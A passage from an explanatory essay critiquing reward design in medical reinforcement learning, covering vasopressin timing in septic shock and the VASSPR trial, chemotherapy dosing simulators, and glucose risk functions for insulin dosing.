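| Mean arterial pressure back to 65 mmHg or more within four hours | +1 | 5 points |
| Lower norepinephrine dose within four hours | +1 | 5 points |

Because of the hourly point for survival, a patient who dies can score as high as one who leaves intensive care alive. The Bottom Line gives the example of a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours and another who dies in intensive care after 44. Both score 24 points. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the patient who died scores slightly higher, at 22.8 points to 21.4. Twenty hours of survival offset a death in this study's reward, compared with 200 steps under Zou and colleagues' formula.

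Because of the time windows, the short-term terms can reward a single improvement several times. Suppose a SOFA score falls from 8 to 7 and stays there. If the program compares each hour's score with the score six hours later, it counts that fall six times and adds 18 points, almost enough to offset the penalty for a death. The Bottom Line calls this double-counting, since the learning method already takes future rewards into account. The terms also reward improvement without penalizing deterioration. A patient whose score rises by a point and then falls back therefore generates more reward than one whose score stays the same. Potential-based shaping would prevent this.

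Some of these points may come from swapping one drug for another. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so doctors can reduce the norepinephrine dose, which earns points even if the patient is no better off. The swap can also lower the standard SOFA score, which counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. The reward doesn't penalize vasopressin use itself, and it penalizes a blocked artery or an abnormal heart rhythm only if the harm shows up in the other terms.

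Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to appraising such studies. They note that nobody calibrated the weights against data, and that small hourly rewards could add up to more than the penalty for death. They propose retraining the program with weights that prevent this.

### Whom the rule would treat

In the records from outside California, doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of patients. The rule would have given it to 87%.

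| When vasopressin starts (medians) | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine dose, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate, mmol/L | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The two columns describe different patients, because the doctors' medians cover 3,186 people and the rule's cover 8,884. The rule differed from doctors' practice mostly in who should get vasopressin, and the typical starting time differed by only an hour. In the Boston data, the rule's median starting time was later than the doctors', at 5 hours compared with 4. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, just 14% got it in the hour the rule advised.

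The lack of a penalty for vasopressin may partly explain why the rule used it so widely. Other factors probably contributed, since most of Zou and colleagues' policies also recommended the drug heavily despite a penalty for it. The learning method could be one of them because, according to The Bottom Line, it did not penalize actions that doctors had never taken in a given state. Three quarters of the doctors' vasopressin starts came at norepinephrine doses of 0.17 µg/kg/min or more, while a quarter of the rule's came at 0.08 or less, where the records hold few examples to learn from.

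### Two estimates of the benefit

The first test used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the rule would have. The rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients, the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, so the true difference could be zero.

The 31-point difference doesn't measure lives saved. About 41% of the outside patients died in hospital. If the 31 points are on the reward's original scale, preventing every one of those deaths would remove penalties of only about 8 points per patient. The rest would have to come from extra hours in the record and better short-term measurements. Kalimouttou and colleagues also report the difference for each part of the reward, ranging from 25 for lactate to 35 for norepinephrine. These add up to 149 rather than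 31, so the researchers presumably rescaled them. At most, the test shows that the rule does better on this reward.

The second test looked at deaths directly. For each hour, the researchers recorded whether the doctor's action matched the rule, then compared the odds of death, adjusting for the patient's condition. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). If agreement caused the whole difference, and the ratio held for the entire stay, mortality would fall from 41% to about 36%. That would be a remarkable result for the timing of one familiar drug. Murray and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of trials in which vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the risk of death by 5% (interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase).

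An odds ratio for deaths is much easier to interpret than a difference in points, but it still measures only an association. The de Nadal study shows how patients whose treatment follows a protocol can survive more often for other reasons. Mortality was 30.6% among patients whose treatment followed the hospital's protocol and 52.6% among the rest. But 63 of the 98 patients in the first group counted as following the protocol because they were not very sick and never needed enough norepinephrine to reach the threshold. The gap remained after adjustment for SOFA and several other factors, but de Nadal still warns against interpreting it as causal.

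OVISS adjusted for more factors, hour by hour, but its records lacked the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control. The researchers calculated that a missing factor could explain the whole result if it changed both the chance of agreement with the learned rule and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46. Prompt, effective antibiotics could plausibly have an effect that large. The researchers also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer bedside care.

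Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule also had less than half the odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49), a difference large enough to raise doubts. Vasopressin may raise the filtering pressure in the kidneys, which could explain the result. But the interval is narrow because there was a lot of data, and that doesn't rule out confounding. According to The Bottom Line, earlier randomized trials of vasopressin had found little improvement in kidney function.

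The researchers also ran checks in which a real treatment effect should not appear, such as whether agreement predicted death in odd rather than even time blocks. It didn't, which is mildly reassuring. Changes to the design were less kind to the rule:

- With every part of the reward weighted equally, the results were no longer statistically significant.
- The same happened with two-hour steps.
- With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio for death moved to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

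Losing significance doesn't necessarily mean there is no effect, but another team could reasonably have made these choices, and none of them changes the patients or the drug. With one-hour steps and a discount factor of 0.90, a death one day away counts for only 1.6 of its 20 points, so Murray and colleagues are wrong that everything from 0.90 to 0.99 stresses long-term rewards. They would also like to see factors of 0.5 to 0.7, but at 0.7 that death would hardly count at all. Their other proposal, making death dominate the reward, would be more informative.

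### The trial of earlier vasopressin

Intermountain Health ran the randomized trial, VASSPR, in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho from February 2024 to July 2025. The trial appeared in *JAMA*, according to Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026).

Each hospital alternated monthly between two strategies, starting with one chosen at random. Under the early strategy, nurses started a fixed dose of vasopressin when the other vasopressors together reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Under the late strategy, they waited until that total reached 0.4 µg/kg/min. An order in the hospital's computer system specified the threshold, but doctors could depart from it for any patient. The trial included every adult who received vasopressors for septic shock and counted each under the strategy in force when treatment began,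 whatever happened later. An ethics board waived consent, partly because both strategies were within normal practice and doctors often have only minutes to act.

Survival at 28 days did not differ significantly. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that other outcomes didn't improve either. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood, was slightly more common with the early strategy. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, told Europa Press that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting an expensive infusion the patient may not need.

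The protocol handles death and organ failure differently from the OVISS reward. Its main outcome is death within 28 days. The main secondary outcome is the number of days without kidney support, from 0 to 28, with a score of −1 for patients who die. The planned analysis uses only the order of the scores, so −1 ranks death below every other result, and −1,000 would give the same answer. A strategy with slightly more deaths could still do better on this secondary outcome if enough survivors needed less kidney support, but readers can check deaths separately in the main outcome. The protocol also lists heart attacks, abnormal rhythms and loss of blood flow to the gut or limbs as separate outcomes.

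### How far the two results conflict

| | OVISS | VASSPR |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A new recommendation every hour, based on many measurements | Start at a fixed dose of other vasopressors |
| Comparison | What doctors did | 0.1 µg/kg/min against 0.4 |
| Who decided the timing | Each patient's doctors | A randomly assigned hospital strategy, which doctors could override |
| Patients in the comparison | 10,217 | 3,959 |
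| Result for deaths | Odds ratio 0.81 with agreement | No significant difference |

VASSPR has the stronger design for estimating a strategy's effect, because it randomly assigned the strategy each patient's hospital was following, but it did not test the OVISS rule. The rule's median starting dose of 0.20 lies between the trial's two thresholds, and its interquartile range, 0.08 to 0.45, includes both. Some patients would therefore have started sooner under the rule than under the trial's early strategy, and others later than under its late strategy.

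The trial does test the simpler message that many people took from OVISS. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* presents an association as an effect in its title and reduces a rule for individual patients to advice to start earlier. The trial is good evidence against that advice, at least for these thresholds in similar hospitals.

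OVISS gave little reason to expect that one early starting point would suit every patient. The researchers also evaluated a strategy of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began, and found no benefit (odds ratio for death 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that outcomes also worsened when doctors started the drug earlier than the rule advised. If each patient has a narrow window for starting, a threshold of 0.1 could be too early for some and 0.4 too late for others, and the two strategies might have similar results overall. The trial is compatible with this idea but doesn't support it, because a drug whose timing hardly matters would produce the same result.

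The trial's designers planned for about 2,050 patients and an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. With nearly twice as many patients, the trial should have been able to detect a difference of around 4 percentage points. The designers expected about 70% of patients to reach the lower threshold, with 40% mortality in that group. If early vasopressin had reduced the odds of death in those patients by as much as OVISS suggested, overall mortality would have fallen by about 3.5 points. The trial therefore had a fair chance of detecting such a benefit but could have missed it, especially if doctors often overrode the strategy.

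When two strategies are about equal on survival, the smaller terms of a reward determine which one a program prefers. A program that earns points for lower norepinephrine doses would tend to start vasopressin early. One that loses points for each hour of vasopressin, or for each case of cardiogenic shock, would tend to wait. Peltan's advice to wait is also based on more than survival, including the cost of an unnecessary infusion.

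### What a direct test would need

Kalimouttou and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. They wrote that even trials with three or four groups might not cover all the ways of using vasopressors, which was a reason to learn a rule from records first, and that the rule needs randomized trials before doctors use it at the bedside. According to HospiMedica, the researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings and then expand nationally. If hospitals simply switched it on, they would produce more observational data instead of the randomized evidence the rule needs.

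A direct trial would randomly assign patients, or hospitals month by month, to care with or without the rule's hourly advice. The software would have to use the measurements available when it gives the advice, whereas the study averaged readings over each hour. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a Cleveland Clinic pilot that is trying out some of the methods such a trial would need. Software in the electronic health record randomly assigns a planned 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin. The pilot uses norepinephrine dose to set the timing, so it doesn't test an individualized rule either, and it is too small to detect a plausible difference in deaths.

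The trial would also need a good simple rule as a comparison. OVISS did better than three simple rules, but these started vasopressin late, for example when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min. Murray and colleagues suggest fairer ones, such as starting when norepinephrine exceeds 0.25 µg/kg/min, when lactate exceeds 2 mmol/L or six hours after the onset of shock. If the learned rule can't do better than one of these, hospitals have little reason to install it. The difference in mortality may be small, and only patients for whom the two rules disagree can contribute to it. With individual randomization, detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 31% would take about 17,000 patients, more than four times as many as VASSPR had.

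The researchers would have to decide which version of the rule to test before enrolling anyone. A version trained with equal weights, or with death dominating the reward, might treat different patients, and a trial of one version wouldn't show whether the others work. Other teams would need access to the model to compare versions, but The Bottom Line notes that the study's data-sharing statement reads "Data available: No". The trial should also count deaths, kidney support, loss of blood flow and heart problems separately, because the learned rule could score better on the OVISS reward just by lowering norepinephrine doses.

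## Chemotherapy: death, tumor size and toxicity added into one score

Chemotherapy kills cancer cells, but it also damages healthy ones, including the white blood cells that fight infection. A higher dose usually shrinks the tumor more but makes the patient sicker, and patients can die of either the cancer or the treatment. Doctors commonly give the maximum dose for some time, then stop the drug so the patient can recover. In *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) doubted that this is the best way to keep tumors small and proposed using reinforcement learning to search for better schedules. They said nobody had yet applied reinforcement learning to cancer.

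The researchers used simulated patients, as has most later work on chemotherapy doses, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology*. They had to write the equations that determine which patients die before they could run a policy and count the deaths.

### Points for death, toxicity and tumor size

Zhao and colleagues describe a patient by two numbers, toxicity $W$ and tumor size $M$. Once a month for six months, the program chooses a dose $D$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the maximum acceptable dose. The full model appears in Yufan Zhao's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning Design for Cancer Clinical Trials* (2009):

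$$W_{t+1}=W_t+0.1\max(M_t,M_0)+1.2\,(D_t-0.5)$$

$$M_{t+1}=M_t+0.15\max(W_t,W_0)-1.2\,(D_t-0.5)$$

$W_0$ and $M_0$ are the patient's starting values. Doses above 0.5 add toxicity and counter tumor growth, and doses below 0.5 do the opposite. A larger tumor also makes the patient sicker, and a sicker patient's tumor grows faster. A tumor that reaches zero never comes back.

The risk of dying in a given month depends on both numbers at the end of it:

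$$p=1-\exp\!\left(-e^{\,\mu_0+W_{t+1}+M_{t+1}}\right)$$

The constant $\mu_0$ sets the baseline risk. One extra unit of either toxicity or tumor size multiplies the death rate by about 2.7.

| What happens in the month | Points |
|---|---|
| The patient dies | −60, with no other points |
| Toxicity rises by 0.5 or more | −5 |
| Toxicity falls by 0.5 or more | +5 |
| The tumor grows by 0.5 or more | −5 |
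| The tumor shrinks by 0.5 or more but remains | +5 |
| The tumor is gone | +15 |

The program adds up the points over six months without discounting. Zhao and colleagues set a high penalty for death because survival is the main outcome in most large cancer trials, and they also set a fairly high bonus for a cure. They don't derive any of the numbers from evidence.

The penalty for one death equals the penalties for twelve months of rising toxicity. Since treatment lasts only six months, the toxicity penalties can add up to at most half the penalty for a death. Small increases in toxicity are not penalized. If toxicity rises by 0.49 every month, this multiplies the death rate by about 19 after six months, but the toxicity term subtracts nothing from the score. The program can learn to avoid these increases only from the deaths that follow.

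Two thirds of patients can never earn the 5 points for a shrinking tumor. The points require a drop of 0.5, but even the maximum dose shrinks a tumor by only 0.6 minus 0.15 times the patient's toxicity, so toxicity must be 0.67 or less. Starting toxicity is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the toxicity value in the equation never falls below the patient's starting level.

As the formula is written, the reward adds 15 points for every month that the tumor is gone. If the tumor vanishes in the third month, these points total 60 by the sixth, as much as a death subtracts. A patient who dies also loses the points for the remaining months, so a death lowers the total more if the tumor has vanished than if it persists.

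### One month, two doses

Take a patient who started with a toxicity and tumor size of 1, and who now has a toxicity of 2 and a tumor of 0.1. With $\mu_0$ set to −4 for this example, half and full doses compare as follows:

| | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity after the month | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Tumor size after the month | 0.4 | 0 |
| Risk of death | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| Points if the patient survives | 0 | 15 − 5 = 10 |
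| Expected points if a death scores −60 | −12.0 | −6.7 |
| Expected points if a death scores −300 | −60.0 | −64.0 |

With the published penalty of 60, the program selects the full dose, which clears the tumor but adds almost 4 percentage points of mortality. It would still select the full dose until the risk of death passed 31%. With a penalty above about 200, it would switch to the half dose.

A dose between these two does better than either. At 0.84, the drug just clears the tumor, and the risk of death is 20.1%, almost the same as with the half dose. A unit of drug adds 1.2 to toxicity and takes 1.2 off the tumor, and both count equally toward death, so up to 0.84 the dose affects survival only in later months. Above that, it also affects survival this month. If the program can choose any dose, the size of the death penalty therefore hardly matters for this month's decision.

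### The learned policy against ten fixed doses

The program learned from 1,000 simulated patients who had received random doses. Zhao and colleagues then ran what they called a virtual phase III trial, with 200 new patients on the learned policy and 200 on each of ten fixed doses. These are some of the results after six months:

| Treatment | Toxicity | Tumor size | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose of 0.1 | −0.41 | 4.74 | 24.0% |
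| Fixed dose of 0.4 | 1.22 | 2.65 | 37.7% |
| Fixed dose of 0.7 | 3.02 | 1.20 | 27.5% |
| Fixed dose of 1.0 | 5.14 | 0.26 | 0.3% |
| Learned policy | 1.28 | 1.99 | 44.2% |

Compared with the best fixed dose, 0.4, the learned policy caused about the same toxicity and left tumors a quarter smaller. It usually started with high doses and then lowered them, from an average of 0.72 in the first month to 0.30 in the last. One patient received doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00, which cleared the tumor, and then almost nothing.

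A fixed dose is easy to beat because it continues after the tumor has vanished. A rule such as "full dose until the tumor is gone, then stop" would have been a harder test. Zhao and colleagues say that they don't know how different point values would change the policy, and that their model doesn't distinguish toxicity that heals from toxicity that doesn't. Other researchers have since used simulated cancer patients to learn policies from preferences between outcomes, without assigning points.

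### Survival time in place of points

Zhao's dissertation describes a second design, for advanced lung cancer, which led to a journal article in 2011. Patients receive a first course of chemotherapy and, if they live long enough, a second one with a different drug. The program chooses both drugs and when to start the second course. Its reward is the patient's total survival time, split into the time lived during the first course, up to 2.8 months, and the time from then until death. Since both parts measure survival time, the designer doesn't have to assign points.

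As with the AI Clinician, toxicity now counts only if it shortens life. This matters especially for the second course, because the three US-approved drugs for it seemed to offer similar survival but had very different side effects. A program rewarded only for survival would choose among them on small or chance differences in survival and ignore the differences in side effects, which patients would notice most. The dissertation accepts that quality of life also matters but gives priority to survival.

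Some patients leave a trial before they die, so nobody knows how long they lived. Zhao adapted the learning method to use their records. If a patient left alive after ten months, the method penalizes a predicted survival of eight months but not one of fourteen. This assumes that leaving is unrelated to the risk of death, but the dissertation says some patients leave because their side effects are too severe for treatment to continue. If such patients tend to die sooner, the method will overestimate survival on the most toxic drugs.

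### A charge for every dose

Some simulators do not model the drug's harm. Yauney and Shah (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards for Chemotherapy and Clinical Trial Dosing Regimen*, used a published model of slow-growing brain tumors whose only output is the tumor's average diameter. Without a penalty for treatment, nothing in the reward discourages dosing, and their program gave almost every dose it could, as the clinical trials behind the model had done.

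Yauney and Shah therefore subtracted points for the doses themselves:

$$r_t=(\text{diameter}_t-\text{diameter}_{t+1})-\text{penalty}\times\text{dose strength}$$

At the end, the program gets another 10 points for each millimeter the tumor has shrunk since the start. It loses points for each full-strength cycle of chemotherapy. For the drug temozolomide, it loses 1 point with the small penalty and 5 with the large one. For PCV, a more toxic combination of three drugs, it loses 1 or 10 points.

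The researchers chose these penalties after initial experiments. They describe each penalty as the reduction in tumor diameter that makes a cycle worthwhile, but this leaves out the final reward. Without discounting, each millimeter of shrinkage that lasts until the end adds 11 points to the total reward, so a cycle with a 5-point penalty is worth giving even if it produces just under half a millimeter of lasting shrinkage.

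They tried several setups with 50 simulated patients. When every patient had to follow the same schedule at full strength, the penalties had these effects:

| Penalty | Temozolomide cycles, out of 30 | Average reduction in diameter | PCV cycles, out of 6 | Average reduction in diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 62.2% | 6 | 19.3% |
| Small | 9 | 54.1% | 4 | 13.3% |
| Large | 5 | 46.3% | 3 | 8.1% |

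In this model, most temozolomide cycles add little. Removing 20 of them reduced tumor shrinkage by only 8 percentage points, while removing two PCV cycles reduced the benefit by almost a third. Some patients did much worse than average. With the large penalty, one patient's tumor grew by 6%, although the full temozolomide schedule would have shrunk it by 70%. When the program could vary both the schedule and the strength for each patient, tumors shrank by an average of only 7% with the large penalty.

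The simulation shows how much tumor reduction patients lose when they skip cycles. It can't show which penalty is right, because no simulated patient gets sick from the drugs. A doctor who knows how harmful a cycle is could use the table without the penalties.

Yauney and Shah also tried replacing the penalty with a limit of ten temozolomide cycles per patient. The program used most of them early and reduced tumor diameters by 39.9% on average. It can't have found the best schedule, because the nine-cycle schedule in the table is also within the limit and achieved a 54.1% reduction in a similar group of patients. The program may have missed it because its inputs were the month and the recent tumor measurements, but not the number of cycles left. The poor result therefore doesn't show that limits work worse than penalties.

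Some new work still represents toxicity only as a penalty on the dose. *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning* (Kidane, Motayed and Wang, 2026) simulates a tumor in much more detail over ten years of treatment, with 21 groups of cells that range from highly sensitive to highly resistant to the drug. The model has no equation for the patient's health or risk of death. The reward subtracts 400 for each unit of tumor cells over time, 500 for each unit left at the end, and 4,000 for each unit of drug. A unit of drug therefore lowers the reward as much as ten units of tumor cells carried for the same time. The weights come from earlier studies of similar equations, and nobody can say how much nausea or infection a unit of drug represents.

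Kidane and colleagues compared two learned policies with a schedule from optimal control theory, which computes the best doses directly from the equations. In a standard patient, that schedule shrank the tumor by 87.7% and the learned policies shrank it by 89.1% and 86.9%, all with similar amounts of drug. A learned policy can leave a smaller final tumor than this schedule because the schedule minimizes a cost function that also includes tumor size throughout the ten years.

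The learned policies were also trained for a slightly different objective than the schedule. Kidane and colleagues took their reward directly from the function that the schedule minimizes, but they trained with a discount factor of 0.995 over 100 steps, so at the start of treatment the tumor's final size counted for only about 61% of its stated weight.

A designer can also restrict the available doses. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (Shiranthika, 2021) simulated young patients, pregnant women and elderly people with other illnesses, and set the available doses for each type of patient. Such a restriction can protect vulnerable patients whatever the reward's weights are, but it is also a judgment about acceptable harm that does not appear in the reward formula.

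### When some toxicity is a good sign

Side effects can also show that a drug is working. Many chemotherapy drugs cause neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells called neutrophils. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (life-threatening, because of the risk of infection). Patients who develop some neutropenia tend to live longer than those who develop none, presumably because enough of the drug has reached their cells.

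Maier, Hartung and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement learning and Bayesian data assimilation for model-informed precision dosing in oncology*, built a reward around this pattern for the drug paclitaxel, which patients receive every three weeks for six cycles. A cycle scores +1 if the patient's worst neutropenia is grade 1, 2 or 3, −1 if it is grade 0, and −2 if it is grade 4. If $p_0$ and $p_4$ are the chances of grades 0 and 4, the expected reward for a cycle is

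$$(1-p_0-p_4)-p_0-2p_4=1-2p_0-3p_4$$

A higher dose is therefore worth giving if it lowers the chance of grade 0 by more than 1.5 times the increase in the chance of grade 4. Maier and colleagues say they gave more weight to avoiding an immediate life-threatening condition than to the longer survival associated with neutropenia. They don't explain why the two penalties are 2 and 1 rather than, say, 10 and 1. The reward is also no lower for grade 3 than for grade 1.

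This reward includes neither death nor tumor size. It accounts for survival only by penalizing grade 0, meaning no neutropenia, because neutropenia is associated with longer survival. That association may not hold when a program raises the dose to cause neutropenia. Some patients may have no neutropenia because their bone marrow is unusually resilient, even though the drug is reaching the tumor. For them, a higher dose would add risk with little benefit.

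Because the reward changes sharply between toxicity grades, uncertainty about the grade matters. Suppose a high dose has a 70% chance of grade 3 toxicity and a 30% chance of grade 4, while a lower dose has an 80% chance of grades 1 to 3, a 15% chance of grade 0 and a 5% chance of grade 4. A method that considers only the most likely result scores both doses +1, but the expected reward is 0.10 for the high dose and 0.55 for the lower one.

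Maier and colleagues account for this by simulating many patients who are consistent with what doctors know. In one version, they also update the simulation with the patient's own blood counts as treatment proceeds. They report that their methods could substantially reduce both grade 4 and grade 0 neutropenia compared with existing dosing methods.

Zhao and colleagues invented their equations to illustrate a generic cancer, but researchers estimated this simulator's parameters from clinical studies, as others had done for the brain tumor model. The simulator also predicts something doctors can measure in every cycle, so they would find out within weeks if it was wrong about a patient. Checking the survival benefit that justifies the penalty for grade 0 would take much longer.

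### Training and testing on the same equations

The results for simulated patients depend on how the designer assumes toxicity affects survival. In the worked example above, toxicity and tumor size affected the risk of death equally. Suppose that toxicity counted twice as much, with the baseline adjusted so that the half dose still carried a 20% risk. The full dose would then carry a 39% risk, up from 24%. With the points unchanged, including −60 for a death, the expected score for the full dose would fall from −6.7 to −17.4, below the −12.0 for the half dose, and the program would switch to the half dose.

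The virtual phase III trial couldn't have revealed a mistake in this assumption, because it used the same equations as the training. Its 44% survival rate shows that the program learned those equations well. In a trial with patients, the number of deaths from toxicity would depend on biology rather than on the designer's equations.

Researchers often vary the simulated patients to make such tests harder. Kidane and colleagues criticize earlier work, including Padmanabhan, Meskin and Haddad's *Reinforcement learning-based control of drug dosing for cancer chemotherapy treatment* (2017), for testing too few kinds of patient. They tested their own two policies on 100 virtual patients whose tumor growth and drug sensitivity differed from the standard values by up to 10%. The average tumor reduction fell only from 89.1% to 84.1% for one policy and from 86.9% to 82.8% for the other.

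*Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy* found that learned policies coped better with differences between patients than schedules from optimal control theory. The learned policies could periodically check a patient's bone marrow density and adjust the dose. The result is good evidence that feedback helps when patients differ from the average. But these tests change only the numbers in the model's equations, so if the model leaves out lasting nerve damage, for example, no virtual patient can develop it.

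A better test would train a policy under one assumption about toxicity and evaluate it under several others. In Zhao and colleagues' model, researchers could halve or double the weight of toxicity in the risk of death, or make part of the toxicity permanent. If the learned policy beat simple rules in every version, its advantage would depend less on a guess about toxicity. If it beat them only in the version it was trained on, researchers would know which fact about patients they most needed to measure.

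Zhao and colleagues suggest analyzing records from past trials to find what predicts long-term survival, and using the results to build a more realistic reward. This would replace some guesses with data, but it would bring back the confounding that affects sepsis studies, possibly in the opposite direction. Doctors may give lower doses to frail patients, who are more likely to die anyway. A model fitted to these records could underestimate the danger of high doses, and a program trained on that model would recommend too much of the drug.

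## Insulin dosing: how rewards weigh low glucose against high

A chemotherapy reward has to compare tumor size with toxicity, which share no unit. With insulin, blood glucose reflects both the main benefit and the main harm. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much drives it low. A sensor under the skin can measure glucose every five minutes, so a program gets feedback quickly. The designer still has to decide how many points to subtract for each glucose level.

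Weighing low glucose against high is hard because they do harm on different timescales. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (Yamagata, O'Kane and colleagues, 2020) notes that low glucose can kill, while long periods of high glucose permanently damage the eyes, nerves, kidneys and blood vessels. An excessive dose can cause a dangerous low within hours. Most of the damage from high glucose builds up over years, although extreme highs can also cause an emergency. A reward for insulin dosing therefore has to compare an immediate risk with a small contribution to kidney disease decades later.

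Doctors mostly avoid weighing low glucose against high by setting separate targets for each. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (Beolet, Adenis and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual ones, in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). Patients should spend more than 70% of the time between 70 and 180 (called time in range), less than 4% below 70, less than 1% below 54 and less than 25% above 180. These targets don't specify how many hours of high glucose are as bad as one hour of low glucose, but a reward that adds up points has to set that number.

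### A scale on which 70 counts the same as 180

Many designers start from a risk function by the diabetes researcher Boris Kovatchev and colleagues. It addresses an imbalance in the ordinary glucose scale, where dangerous lows span only 50 mg/dL (20 to 70) and highs span 420 (180 to 600). If a reward measured only the distance from normal, the highs would far outweigh the lows.

Taking the logarithm of glucose spreads out the low readings. An exponent $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$ then make the scale symmetric, so that 20 is as far below zero as 600 is above it, and 70 is as far below as 180 is above:

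$$(\ln 600)^{\alpha}-\beta=\beta-(\ln 20)^{\alpha},\qquad (\ln 180)^{\alpha}-\beta=\beta-(\ln 70)^{\alpha}$$

These two equations give $\alpha=1.084$ and $\beta=5.381$. A multiplier of 1.509 puts the ends of the scale at $\pm\sqrt{10}$, so that the risk runs from 0 to 100:

$$f(g)=1.509\,\big[(\ln g)^{1.084}-5.381\big],\qquad \text{risk}(g)=10\,f(g)^2$$

At a glucose level of 70 mg/dL, $(\ln 70)^{1.084}$ is 4.797, so $f$ is −0.881 and the risk is 7.8. At 180 mg/dL, $f$ is 0.879 and the risk is 7.7. The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL.

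The researchers assumed that glucose levels of 70 and 180 mg/dL are about equally risky and chose the constants to match. They did not derive this from counts of deaths or damaged kidneys. When a program adds up this risk over time, the assumption determines how many hours of high glucose count as much as an hour of low glucose. Each reading at 50 mg/dL scores 22.5, so an hour at 50 counts almost exactly as much as an hour at 250 and about as much as three hours at 180.

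The curve also makes a program more cautious when its predictions disagree. Yamagata and colleagues' controller predicts glucose with five neural networks and averages the risk of their predictions. Suppose half the predictions for a dose are 50 mg/dL and half are 150. The average prediction is 100, which carries a risk of only 0.5, but the average risk is 12.7. A steady 180 has a lower risk, so the controller would choose that instead. This protects patients only if some of the networks predict the low. In tests on nine virtual patients, the controller kept glucose between 20 and 600 on every test day for five of them and on no test day for a sixth.

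### A function that fears lows more

The Magni function, named after the engineer Lalo Magni, has the same form with different constants. Yuhan Tang (2025), in *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning*, uses it to train a program that recommends diet and exercise:

$$\text{risk}(g)=10\,\Big(3.35506\,\big[(\ln g)^{0.8353}-3.7932\big]\Big)^2$$

| Glucose, mg/dL | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
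|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.4 | 75.3 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 50.3 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 22.3 |
| 112 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 139 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| 400 | 57.0 | 50.3 |

Under the Magni function, a glucose of 70 mg/dL is as bad as 280 and about seven times as bad as 180. The best reading is also higher, at 139 instead of 112, which is further from the dangerous lows. A program trained on this function should therefore leave glucose moderately high for longer. Many doctors would accept that for a patient who lives alone or doesn't feel lows coming, but they might not for a young patient who has decades to develop complications.

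Small errors in how papers print these formulas can matter a great deal. Yamagata and colleagues give the Kovatchev risk a multiplier of 15.09, although squaring 1.509 and multiplying by 10 gives 22.8. That slip is harmless because the reward has only one term. Tang gives the unit of glucose in the Magni formula as millimoles per liter (mmol/L), but the constants work only with mg/dL, in which readings are about 18 times larger. With mmol/L, the risk would be about 700 at the lower limit of the target range and about 360 at the upper limit, and it would keep falling until glucose reached some 2,500 mg/dL. Tang describes a curve that penalizes lows more than highs, so the mistake may be only in the text. But anyone who copied the formula and unit together would train a program to withhold insulin, which could kill a patient.

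### Scores in pieces and a penalty of 15,000

The simplest alternative to a risk curve is a binary reward, which gives 1 point to a reading between 70 and 180 and 0 to any other. Its average is the time in range, so the program maximizes the figure that doctors look at first. But it gives the same score of 0 to readings of 40, 65, 185 and 400.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided the scale into more pieces. They arrived at these points by trial, aiming for more time in range and fewer lows:

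| Next glucose reading, mg/dL | Points |
|---|---|
| 90 to 140 | 1 |
| 70 to 90, or 140 to 180 | 0.1 |
| Above 180, up to 300 | −0.4, falling steadily to −1 |
| Below 70, down to 30 | −0.6, falling steadily to −1 |
| Below 30 or above 300 | −1 |

Most of the change in reward comes from the steps at the edges of the target range. A fall in glucose from 71 to 69 loses 0.71 points, but a further fall from 69 to 40, which could leave a patient unconscious, loses only another 0.29. The program is therefore penalized much more for letting a low happen than for letting it get worse.

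*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that advises people with type 1 diabetes on when to inject insulin and when to eat. Its penalty grows as glucose moves further outside the target range. A reading of 125 mg/dL earns 100 points, and the points fall to zero at 70 and at 180. Each mg/dL below 70 subtracts 7 points, and each mg/dL above 180 subtracts 2.

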